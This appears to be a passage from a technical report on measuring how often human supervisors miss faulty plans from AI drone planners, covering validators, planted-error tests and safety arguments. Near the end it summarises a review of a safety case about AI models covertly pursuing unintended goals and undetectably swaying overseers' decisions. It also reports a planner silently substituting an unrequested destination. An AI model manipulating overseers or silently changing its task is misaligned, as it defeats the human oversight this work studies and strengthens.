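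In a similar experiment from the same Berlin laboratory, trainees encountered rare wrong diagnoses instead. They did check later diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate the problem. The benefit seems specific to the kind of failure trainees encounter. Since a bad plan is a wrong recommendation, a supervisor should practise on bad plans. Practice with a validator that fails to give a warning may not improve how she checks routes.

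Suppose this training raises the share of bad plans that she fully checks from 60 to 80 per cent. If, as assumed earlier, she misses 10 per cent of the bad plans she fully checks and 90 per cent of the rest, her overall miss rate would fall from 42 to 26 per cent. This is a useful improvement, but the rate would still be far above the 0.5 per cent the operator needs.

If every practice fault in training involves an outdated forecast, a supervisor may learn to check forecasts and neglect the terrain. Training may also make her too suspicious of plans, so that she delays sound missions. The effect of training could wear off over a year of good plans, so one session in her first week is probably not enough.

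### Planning first, and limits on workload

An early recommendation can change how a person understands a problem, so the supervisor could work out her own plan before seeing the planner's. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who sketched their own routes chose the bad route less often than those who received it as a suggestion, but the groups were too small for the result to be conclusive. Drawing a complete plan is impractical for a mission with hundreds of waypoints and impossible within a thirty-second veto window.

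In a less demanding version, the supervisor would write down where she expects danger and how much battery she wants left, and only then open the plan. The flight-planning experiment did not test this. It would not help if she used the same outdated forecast as the planner, because her notes would then match the bad plan and reassure her.

Checking 10,000 plans a year thoroughly, at five minutes each, takes about 833 hours, or roughly half of a full-time job. A supervisor who also watches drones during those hours will probably check less, because competing tasks encourage complacency. Keeping other duties out of review time is likely to help more than shortening shifts, since breast-screening specialists' detection did not fall significantly over long sessions.

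Shorter shifts also have a drawback, because they create more handovers. A supervisor who starts at noon may not know that the forecast service failed at ten.

### A second supervisor

With a second supervisor, about 16 hard bad plans would still go ahead each year, even if the two supervisors made independent errors on them. About 155 of the planner's 200 bad plans each year are hard, and each supervisor misses 32 per cent of those, so both would miss about 155 × 0.32², or 16. If each supervisor independently missed only 5 per cent of all bad plans, both would miss 200 × 0.05², or one bad plan every two years.

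The pair may do worse than that because people tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call social loafing. Some staff at the British nuclear site relied on their partner to spot mistakes, and Skitka's pairs of students detected no more silent failures than students working alone. If having a colleague raised each supervisor's miss rate on hard plans from 32 to 57 per cent, the pair would miss as many errors as one supervisor working alone, since 0.57² is about 0.32.

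An operator can try to prevent this by having the two supervisors work at different times and record their verdicts separately. Giving them different data, such as forecasts from two suppliers, would help further. Such a rule can easily lapse, as it did in the hospital study, where the nurses almost never checked independently. Adding checkers also causes more delays. If either supervisor can reject a plan and each wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound ones, the pair could reject almost 4 per cent of sound plans.

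### What plan validators can test

A plan validator applies the same rules to every plan, however many it checks, but it can use only the rules and data engineers have given it. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a simple validator for drones. A language model turns a typed request into a list of commands, and a separate layer checks every motion command before it reaches the autopilot. The layer enforces a permitted altitude range and a boundary around the take-off point. It changes a forbidden altitude to a permitted one, and it blocks any command that would cross the boundary and reports the failure to the planner.

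Engineers can verify such a geometric check without understanding the language model. But a drone can stay inside the boundary and still fly to the wrong place because its camera software located something incorrectly, or meet an obstacle that appeared after planning. Uysal and colleagues ran 108 requests in simulation to see how the system behaved, not to measure its success rate. More generally, Samani and Atkeson (2026) note in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict.

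*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a validator with more rules. In the simulation, a drone searches for a victim and a rover then drives to the position it reports. Just before each action, the validator checks that the robot is available and has the necessary skill, that the destination is valid and matches the request, and that the steps are in the right order. Eight of the 20 scenarios contained deliberate faults. When the planner had all the rules in its prompt but nothing enforced them, 23 per cent of its steps were invalid and were sent to the robots. With enforcement, no invalid steps were sent (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 8 per cent). In a second set of 20 scenarios, which used the software for a humanoid and a four-legged robot without moving any machines, the rates were 26 per cent without enforcement and zero with it.

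These results show that telling a planner the rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them. They are weaker evidence of how many bad plans the program would catch in service, because the rules covered every type of fault in the drone test: unavailable robots, destinations outside the permitted area, and missing or corrupt positions. The program would probably miss a wrong position if it was a valid number inside the area.

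Liu and colleagues also found that planners given more information made mistakes that were harder to spot. When a user asked for a red cube to be taken to a rooftop helipad that was not among the known locations, a planner with no list of skills invented a location. A planner with the full list of skills, places and rules substituted a different, real destination without flagging the change. The program caught this error because it compared the destination with the request, but a supervisor skimming the plan could easily miss it because she would recognise the place name.

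### Simulated flights and language-model judges

Some faults appear only when the plan runs. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) uses two stages to check drone programs written by a language model. It first examines the code for invalid commands and missing parts of the mission, then runs the program in a simulator and examines the flight path. If either stage finds a fault, the planner receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to 15 times in the main test. If it still fails, the mission goes to a person.

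The simulated flight found many faults that the code check could not. Of 293 programs, 151 passed the code check but only 48 passed every check. When the researchers left out the simulated flight, delivery programs flew into a building in eight of ten runs. A supervisor who looks for faults by reading a plan's code, as Ji and colleagues' drone operators could, may miss such faults too, because a program can look correct and still hit a building.

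Across five types of mission, with ten simulated runs of each, the success rate rose from 34 per cent for the planner's first program to 88 per cent with validation and retries. The second figure needs some caution because Astu and colleagues count a run as successful when both stages accept a program, and a language model makes some of those decisions, including whether the flight path meets the requirements. In a test on 15 flight paths, the model accepted 3 of the 12 that an expert rejected. With so small a sample, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. They conclude that the model cannot serve as a safeguard by itself.

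Other language-model judges have done much worse. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment in which GPT-4, an older model, judged its own plans for stacking blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A conventional program determined which plans were valid by testing them against the rules of the task. Newer models may judge better, but a judge with the same training as the planner may make the same mistakes.

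*As You Wish* (2026) uses language models in place of human oversight for farm robots' missions. One model writes formal rules about what must happen and in what order, and a separate model does the verification. Formal rules make the check more exact, but the rules themselves can be wrong. If the planner and the rule-writing model both take "the north field" to mean the same wrong field, the plan will satisfy the rules despite the error.

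### Checking before an irreversible action

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, separate actions that a rover can undo from those it cannot. Whatever the planner proposes, the rover may try a reversible action unless a necessary condition is known to be false. Before an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a powered unit and damaging the connector, it must confirm every condition with its sensors. A validator that required proof of every condition before every action would be slow and could sometimes leave the robot with no permitted move.

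In 58 runs of a detailed lunar simulation, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed condition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more. The software withheld all 23. It also allowed no hazardous action in 21,000 simpler trials with accurate sensors. A rule that let the rover act unless a condition was known to be false allowed a hazardous action in 7 per cent of those trials. Huang and colleagues prove that the software's stricter rule cannot allow a hazardous action if the sensors and the description of the actions are correct.

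Under the proof, safety depends on the sensors rather than the planner. In the detailed simulation, 0.72 per cent of sensor values were wrong. The simpler trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2 per cent, but 2 in 1,000 at 5 per cent and 4 in 1,000 at 10 per cent. Those trials treated sensor errors as independent, but a long shadow near the lunar pole might distort several readings at once. All the detailed runs also used the same language model. The rule offers no protection if an engineer forgets to list a condition.

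The rover also needs permission from Earth for some irreversible actions, and a reply takes about five minutes. The software makes the rover wait for it, so the action does not happen if nobody answers. This is safer than a veto with a countdown, where the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. But the software cannot check whether the flight controller was right to approve an action, so a safety argument that relies on her still needs a miss rate for her.

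### A validator in the running example

Suppose the operator in the running example installs a validator that catches 95 per cent of the easy bad plans and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and that a sound plan replaces each plan the validator rejects.

| | Easy plans | Hard plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans from the planner | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Bad plans left after the validator | 2.25 | 77.5 | About 80 |
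| Share of those the supervisor misses | 2% | 32% | 31% |
| Bad plans executed per year | 0.05 | 24.8 | About 25 |

The validator removes 60 per cent of the bad plans, but the number executed falls only by half, from 50 to 25. The supervisor is as skilled as before, but her overall miss rate rises from 25 to 31 per cent because the validator has removed most of the bad plans she would have caught.

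An engineer who multiplied average test results would not notice this. If the manufacturer tested the validator on faults spread evenly over all plans, nine in ten of which are easy, it would appear to miss only 9.5 per cent. The supervisor missed 5 per cent in the same kind of test. Multiplying the two gives 200 × 0.095 × 0.05, or 0.95 executed bad plans a year, which seems to meet the operator's target of one, but the true number is about 25.

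Even 25 may be too low. The validator cuts the share of bad plans the supervisor sees from 2 to 0.8 per cent, and people miss a larger share of bad plans when they are rare. For the ideal observer described earlier, who has a *d*′ of 3.29 and weighs misses and false alarms equally, that change would raise the miss rate from 32 to about 43 per cent. The supervisor may also check less because she knows that the validator has already approved the plan.

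Retries can undo much of the benefit. If the validator returns rejected plans to the planner, a planner that keeps getting a mission wrong has several chances to produce a bad plan that passes. Suppose it makes four bad attempts at a hard mission, and the validator has an even chance of catching each one. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single attempt. Many retries do occur in practice. In Astu and colleagues' test, missions to inspect a radio tower needed 12.8 attempts on average. An operator could allow only one or two retries, then pass the mission to the supervisor and tell her why the validator rejected the earlier plans.

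### Sending only some plans to the supervisor

Selective review gives the supervisor more time for each plan by letting the rest go ahead without her. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied how much review different AI systems need to reach the same reliability. Their 16 systems answered questions about patients' records in 750 cases and stated how confident they were in each answer. Cases below a chosen level of confidence went to human review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

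*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of cases that the system handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those cases, and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the others.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent accuracy, the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the second only 29.6 per cent. A system needs less review if its confidence better predicts which of its answers are wrong. An operator therefore cannot tell from a planner's average error rate how many plans a person has to review.

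These figures assume a success rate for the reviewers, so Chatrath and colleagues suggest stating the lowest rate at which the arrangement would still meet its target. They also point out that the cases sent to reviewers may be harder than average, which would make an average success rate too optimistic. A target of 76 per cent is modest compared with the operator's limit of one executed bad plan in 10,000.

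Some methods leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers to keep the analysis simple. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for both reviewer error and the hours available for review. If no arrangement meets all the limits, its method does not allow the system to work without review or the threshold to be relaxed after the test errors are seen. This rule is sensible for plan review too, although the paper is theoretical and does not measure reviewers' performance.

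Suppose the operator keeps the validator but sends the supervisor only the 1,000 hard plans each year. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes her about 83 hours instead of 833. Bad plans make up nearly 8 per cent of what she sees, which should also make her less likely to miss them.

| What the supervisor reviews after the validator | Plans per year | Bad plans executed per year |
|---|---|---|
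| All plans | 10,000 | 25 |
| Only hard plans | 1,000 | 27 |
| Only hard plans, with extra time halving her miss rate | 1,000 | 15 |
| Only hard plans, but the selection overlooks a fifth of them | 800 | 38 |

Selective review would be a bad choice without the validator, because all 45 easy bad plans would go ahead unseen. With the validator, the supervisor loses almost nothing by skipping the easy plans and may benefit considerably from the extra time. The last row shows the danger that even a skilled supervisor cannot catch errors the screening step releases, because they never reach her. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) notes the same problem in a similar arrangement where a language model does the reviewing.

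The planner's own confidence may be a poor basis for the selection, since relying on an old forecast would not lower it. Samani and Atkeson describe a more careful method, called KnowNo, in which a robot asks a person whenever more than one action scores above a threshold. Its developers set the threshold using examples with known answers, so that the correct action scores above it with a chosen probability. This works only if real missions resemble the examples.

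Contradictions in the planner's records might be a better trigger for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of software agents. In 72 per cent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs and none of the agents controlled a vehicle, so the percentages may not apply to planners. Still, a program that looked for such conflicts, for example between the forecast in a plan and the latest wind reading, could flag plans for the supervisor even when the planner rates them as safe.

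Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of the remaining output as well, because without checks a fall in quality would go unnoticed. If the supervisor reviewed 5 per cent of the 9,000 easy plans, she would normally come across a bad one about once in nine years. If a faulty update made the validator pass all 45 easy bad plans, her sample would contain about two a year. She would probably discover the problem within a year or so, after dozens of bad plans had gone ahead.

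## Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a supervisor's miss rate is to slip bad plans, called planted errors, in among real or simulated ones and count how many she accepts. Researchers used this method with old mammograms at an American hospital. Most of the work is in making the plans and working conditions realistic and deciding how much a good result proves.

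### Preparing the plans

The testers first write down what makes a plan bad. For a drone survey, the definition might cover any route that enters restricted airspace, passes within 50 metres of a known obstacle, or would leave less than 20 per cent of the battery on landing under the latest forecast. Without written criteria, a supervisor who accepted a route with a planted error could argue afterwards, perhaps correctly, that the route was safe. Two people who are not taking the test should then independently check every plan against the criteria. They need to check the supposedly sound plans as carefully as the bad ones, because if a supervisor rejected one for a real fault they had missed, the testers would record her catch as a false rejection.

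Where possible, the bad plans should come from the planner itself, because only its own faults show how far its errors are the kind the supervisor tends to miss. Testers can find bad plans in the planner's logs, but most of those identified there are ones that somebody caught, so a test built only from them would leave out the errors the supervisor has been missing. To fill part of this gap, testers can rerun the planner with an outdated forecast or a missing obstacle and keep the bad plans that result. They can use the hazard analysis, which lists the ways a mission could cause harm, to choose which conditions to try.

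Next the testers choose the mix of faults. In the running example, 45 of the year's 200 bad plans are easy and 155 are hard, so a test with 80 bad plans should contain 18 easy ones and 62 hard ones. The testers also decide how many faults of each severity to include, and report results for the most dangerous faults separately. If a validator will screen the planner's output in service, the test should use only bad plans that get past it.

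### Running the test

The testers hide the bad plans at the rate the supervisor would meet them at work, since people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. She works full shifts with her usual screens, drones, radio calls and handovers, because these conditions can quickly affect detection. In a study cited in *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, busy baggage screeners' detection fell after ten minutes.

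For each plan, the testers record whether the supervisor accepted it and how long she took. They include the sound plans so they can calculate her false rejection rate. Her times matter most if plans start automatically unless she rejects them in time. If a faulty plan starts after 30 seconds and she rejects it after 40, the testers count it as a miss.

Some rejections are harder to classify as catches or misses. Suppose a supervisor rejects a route through restricted airspace because it visits the survey sites in an awkward order. She has stopped a bad plan, but the planner may correct the order and send back the same violation. The testers should decide before the test how to count such cases. For example, they could ask for a reason with each rejection, then report the miss rate with these cases counted as catches and again with them counted as misses.

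### How many bad plans are enough

Suppose a supervisor catches all the bad plans in a test. If her true miss rate were *M* and each plan were an independent trial, the probability of this result with *n* bad plans would be (1 − *M*)^*n*. Once that probability falls to 5 per cent or less, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below *M*. The number of bad plans they need is therefore

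*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *M*).

For a miss rate below 5 per cent, this gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 bad plans. If she misses *k* of them, the testers add up the probabilities of every result at least that good:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *M*^*i* (1 − *M*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05, for *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* plans from *n*.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Bad plans needed with no misses | Bad plans needed with one miss |
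|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. The testers should report severe faults separately, because even if the supervisor catches all 80 bad plans, a claim about the ten most dangerous ones rests on ten trials. Ten is too few for the shortcut, and the exact formula supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 26 per cent.

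Statistical software may give a slightly different answer. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end of the range. With no misses, only the upper end matters, so the confidence is really 97.5 per cent, and the testers would need 72 bad plans rather than 59.

They also have to choose the size of the test in advance. If they set it at 59 bad plans but extend it to 93 after seeing one miss, a supervisor whose true miss rate is 5 per cent has about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, because she gets a second attempt.

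Good supervisors can also fail a small test. A supervisor who misses only 1 per cent of bad plans has a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59, but about a 76 per cent chance of passing a 93-plan test that allows one miss. Both tests support the same claim, so a manufacturer that expects its supervisors to do well has a reason to pay for the longer one.

The upper limit is deliberately cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities estimated this way, so the total can be implausible. In the running example, multiplying an upper limit for the planner's error rate by an upper limit for the miss rate would overstate the likely number of executed bad plans by more than the stated 95 per cent confidence level suggests.

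### Several supervisors and the problem of clustering

A manufacturer that needs 300 trials might ask ten supervisors to review 30 bad plans each. If they catch all 300, the formula appears to support a miss rate just below 1 per cent. But the trials are not independent, because a supervisor who always checks the battery margin will probably catch all her battery faults, while a colleague who never checks it may miss several.

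The intra-class correlation, written *ρ*, measures how much more alike one supervisor's results are than results from different supervisors. It would be 0 if knowing who reviewed a plan told the testers nothing about the outcome, and 1 if each supervisor either caught everything or missed everything. Survey statisticians use it to convert clustered trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

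effective trials = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *N* is the total number of trials and *m* the number per person. With a *ρ* of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 trials are worth about 77. Zero misses in 77 trials supports a miss rate below about 3.8 per cent.

| Supervisors | Bad plans each | Effective trials if *ρ* = 0.1 | Upper limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.8% |
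| 10 | 300 | 97 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 9 | 300 | 1.0% |

Showing each supervisor more plans soon stops helping. The effective number of trials from ten people cannot exceed 10/0.1, or 100, however many plans they review. The manufacturer needs more people to support a claimed miss rate of 1 per cent, but many drone operators employ fewer than 60 supervisors.

An operator with only three supervisors could limit its safety argument to those three. Differences between them and other people would then not matter, and the operator could test each supervisor thoroughly, but it would also have to test every new recruit.

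The value of *ρ* is a weak point because a test with no misses gives no information about it. The 0.1 here is an assumption, and testers would need to justify their own value with an earlier test in which people missed some bad plans. Plans can also cluster. If testers make 300 bad plans by varying ten basic faults, a supervisor who does not understand one fault may miss all 30 versions of it.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

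Airports have far more experience with planted errors than anyone who supervises mission planners. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea back to 1964, when Donald Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the American software could also insert an entire fictional bag into the queue.

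In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers. The system was set to put a fake threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. Officers knew it was running. When they pressed the button for a suspected threat, they learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, they examined the bag again without it.

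The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 of these tests, officers who did better on projected images also did better at catching real items, so performance on the images is some guide to real detection. But the officers caught only 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Buser and colleagues conclude that someone who detects 90 per cent of fake threats should not be expected to detect 90 per cent of real ones. An engineer who takes a miss rate from planted plans should allow for a similar gap, although nobody has measured it for plan review.

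Part of the gap may arise because some of the projected images look fake. Buser and colleagues report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one international airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Detection also rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether the officers had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

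Supervisors can recognise planted plans just as easily. A planted route may have an old date in its file name, or follow a coastline that the supervisor remembers from last month. After a test, the operator could ask supervisors to pick out the planted plans from a list of plans they had rejected. If they do much better than chance, they were probably recognising the test rather than the hazard. Having somebody independent prepare the material also helps. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company manages the items used to create Britain's fake threat images and reviews those images for the aviation authorities.

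The airport data can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate because, for bags without a fake threat, the system only counted rejections, and officers make many of those for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. An operator who plants bad plans among real ones has the same problem unless someone checks the real plans that the supervisor rejects.

The data also don't give a precise score for each officer without a lot of testing. Reliability is the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. If an operator plants 100 bad plans a year among four supervisors, each will see 25, so a manager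 should be slow to discipline one of them for a poor year.

### Twenty drivers and a failing car

Carmakers test many people once each. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, the likelihood that the driver and others can avoid harm.

| Class | Share of drivers who can control the situation | Corresponding miss rate | Safety level for a common, potentially fatal hazard |
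|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | Up to 1% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | Up to 10% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | More than 10% | D, the strictest |

The classes give credit for the driver much as the American military's control categories do for the operator. If engineers can show that nine drivers in ten would cope with a failure, they can develop the system to a less demanding level. Unlike the military categories, the classes include a testable number.

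The carmakers' Code of Practice recommends trials with ordinary drivers who do not know what will happen, and requires at least 20 valid trials for class C2. Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) examine this requirement in *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. If all 20 drivers keep control, the formula for zero misses supports a control rate of about 86 per cent, below the 90 per cent in the class definition. They calculate that 29 drivers would all have to keep control for class C2, and 299 for class C1.

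A drawback of the larger test is that even if 99 per cent of drivers could control the failure, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the 29 would not. Weitzel and colleagues add that, strictly, a result holds only for the situation tested, so the manufacturer may have to repeat the trials when the system or the situation changes. Engineers often turn to expert judgement when a test would be too expensive, which brings back the problem the test was supposed to solve.

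Testing each driver only once avoids clustering and keeps the failure a surprise, since a driver who has just felt the steering fail will be ready for the next failure. The equivalent for supervisors would be to give each of 20 people a normal shift containing one bad plan. If all 20 caught it, the operator in the running example could claim a miss rate below 14 per cent and would have to allow for up to 28 executed bad plans a year.

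The classes may also suit an attentive driver better than one who is watching a car drive itself. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) points out that current risk classification does not account for the influence of driving automation. EUCAR's *CoP-ADF* (2022), a newer code of practice for automated driving, covers controllability alongside driver monitoring, trust and misuse.

### Realistic rarity against sample size

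A test takes much longer when planted errors are as rare as real ones, as the earlier example with 50 bad plans showed. The table gives the review time for the sample sizes calculated above, again assuming five minutes per plan, no misses and no clustering.

| Claimed miss rate | Bad plans | Review time if half the plans are bad | Review time if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 10 hours | 246 hours |
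| Below 1% | 299 | 50 hours | 1,246 hours |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours | 2,492 hours |

The operator in the running example needs a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. A realistic test of that rate would involve 29,900 plans, about three years' output from the planner. By the time the test finished, the manufacturer would probably have updated the software and some of the supervisors would have left.

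Planting errors in daily work takes much less extra time, because the supervisor has to review the sound plans anyway. If the operator planted 100 bad plans a year among the 10,000 real ones, the additional reviews would take about eight hours a year. The share of bad plans would rise from 2 to about 3 per cent, which is close enough to normal for most purposes. The operator could support a claimed miss rate of 5 per cent within the first year, but a claim of 1 per cent would need 299 trials, which would take three years to collect.

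Planted errors also change the miss rate they are used to measure. Airports use them partly to make threats less rare and keep officers alert. For the earlier ideal observer that weighs misses and false alarms equally, raising the frequency of errors from 2 to 3 per cent would lower the miss rate from 32 to about 28 per cent. This benefits the operator, but the measured rate applies only while the supervisor regularly receives planted errors. It no longer applies if the operator stops planting them after the safety argument has been approved.

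A shorter test with many bad plans is still useful for comparing two displays or finding a type of fault that everyone misses. It can also quickly rule out a claim. If supervisors miss 10 per cent of bad plans when half of all plans are bad, there is little point in spending months testing whether they miss fewer than 1 per cent at work.

### Planting errors in live operations

Planted plans must never reach a vehicle. The supervisor will accept some of them, so the operator needs a separate program that recognises every planted plan and blocks it after her decision. Suppose she misses 25 of 100 planted plans a year, and the program has to stop those 25. If it failed to stop one in 100 of them, the test would cause an average of 0.25 executed bad plans a year, a quarter of the number the operator can accept from all causes. At one failure in 10,000, the added risk would be negligible.

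The opposite mistake may be more likely. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates no fake is present. A supervisor who gets used to tests might treat a real hazard as another test and respond slowly. The operator can reduce this risk by withholding feedback until the end of the shift and by requiring the same response to every rejected plan, planted or not. But a planted plan takes the place of a real one on the screen, so the operator should not use one when delaying the real plan by a few minutes could be dangerous.

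Blocking works only when the supervisor must approve a plan before it is executed. Nobody should endanger a drone in flight to test whether its supervisor notices, so tests of monitoring belong in a simulator. Tests of short veto windows probably do too, since the plan starts by default if the blocking program is late. Workload is easier to control in a simulator, but the supervisor knows that no vehicle is at risk.

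People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Keeping the programme secret would avoid this, but it would be unfair to staff and would damage trust when somebody found out. The airport compromises by telling officers that tests occur but not when. Most people can't keep up the extra effort over months of ordinary work, though they probably can in a two-day trial with observers in the room. Rewards and penalties make the problem worse, because a supervisor whose bonus depends on her score has a reason to learn what planted plans look like or to reject anything doubtful.

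### What incident records can add

A record without accidents puts only a loose limit on the miss rate. In the running example, after 10,000 missions with no accident, Eypasch and colleagues' shortcut gives an upper limit of three accidents per 10,000 missions. If one in 50 executed bad plans causes an accident, three accidents correspond to 150 executed bad plans. With 200 bad plans a year, an accident-free year therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 75 per cent. Three such years would lower the limit to 25 per cent if the planner, the supervisors and the missions stayed the same.

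An engineer can combine records with test results using Bayesian statistics, by stating how plausible each miss rate seemed before the test and then updating that judgement with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when a test produces no events, it is "better to be candid than conservative" about such earlier information. If the engineer initially treats all miss rates as equally likely, then after 59 catches and no misses there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 4.9 per cent. If earlier incidents instead suggest an average of 10 per cent, and the engineer gives them the weight of 20 plans, the limit rises to 5.9 per cent. Being candid means including the records even when, as here, they make the result worse.

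Reports of incidents and near misses are more useful for designing the test. They show what kinds of fault supervisors have missed, what else was happening at the time and which data nobody opened. To find faults that caused no incident, the operator can ask an independent reviewer, with better data and more time, to recheck a random sample of accepted plans. In the running example, about 50 of the roughly 9,850 plans that the supervisor accepts each year are bad, so a sample of 500 would contain two or three. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the testers can plant copies of these real planner faults that the supervisor missed in the next round.

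## Writing the safety argument and testing it

An engineer who has a measured miss rate for a supervisor still has to explain why it will hold on an ordinary working day. Philip Koopman (2025), who studies the safety of self-driving cars, ties a safety case (another name for a safety argument) to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The environment matters a great deal here because a supervisor's miss rate changes with her workload, her screen and the planner's recent record.

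### An argument for the running example

In the running example, the validator leaves about 80 bad plans a year for the supervisor to catch. Suppose the operator also planted 100 bad plans of the kinds that get past the validator, and she missed 31. This result supports a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that her miss rate is below 40 per cent. The invented operator might write:

> This supervisor lets through fewer than 40 per cent of the bad coastal survey plans that version 4 of the planner produces and version 2 of the validator passes. She reviews at most 50 plans a shift, has no other duties while reviewing, and continues to receive planted errors.

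The test supplies the number, but the operator also needs reasons to think that her future work will resemble the test.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| She can see the error | For each known hazard, a display that reveals it, including a wind forecast from a different supplier than the planner's | The list of hazards is complete |
| She has time | Logs of review times; no plan starts until she accepts it | Nobody presses her to clear a backlog |
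| She is fit and attentive | Shift records; logs of the data she opens | She uses the data she opens |
| She has authority to reject | A rule that nobody may release a plan she has rejected | Her managers follow the rule |
| People can catch this planner's errors | The planted-error test | Planted errors resemble real ones |

At a miss rate of 40 per cent, 32 of the 80 bad plans would go ahead each year, and the operator can accept only one. The argument may be sound, but its conclusion is that the operation is not yet safe enough. To meet the target with this supervisor, the operator would have to cut the bad plans that reach her from 80 a year to 2.5. An engineer who had worked backwards from the target would have claimed a miss rate of 1.25 per cent, and the first four rows of the table would have been the same.

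### Attacking the argument

People who write a safety argument tend to look for evidence that supports it, so a reviewer should try to show that the system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case.

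DeepMind based part of its argument on human oversight, reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill at concealment. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not said who reviewed the model's work, who could approve it, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how they would shut the model down. They also disputed the historical claim. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, although nobody had concealed anything.

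The reviewers added that a model can produce more work than people can realistically check, and that the people checking it are subject to automation bias, time pressure and manipulation. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. If the model also helps to write the monitoring software, its oversight partly depends on the model itself.

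None of this proves that DeepMind's oversight would fail, and the reviewers don't claim it does. They had little contact with the company, which had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. They could not tell whether DeepMind had written the document as research or used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Their strongest criticisms concern missing information, because nobody can test a claim about oversight without knowing what the overseers do.

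The drone operator's argument gives more detail, but each row of its table can be challenged. For example, the second wind forecast may come from the same weather model as the first, even if a different supplier sells it, in which case the supervisor's check is not independent. The operator can address this by tracing both forecasts to their source, then giving the planner an old file in a simulator to see whether the supervisor's screen reveals the discrepancy. The list of hazards is harder to defend, because a hazard that nobody thought of will be missing from both the displays and the test. An independent reviewer who rechecks accepted plans and telephones customers about hazards such as divers in the water might find some of these omissions.

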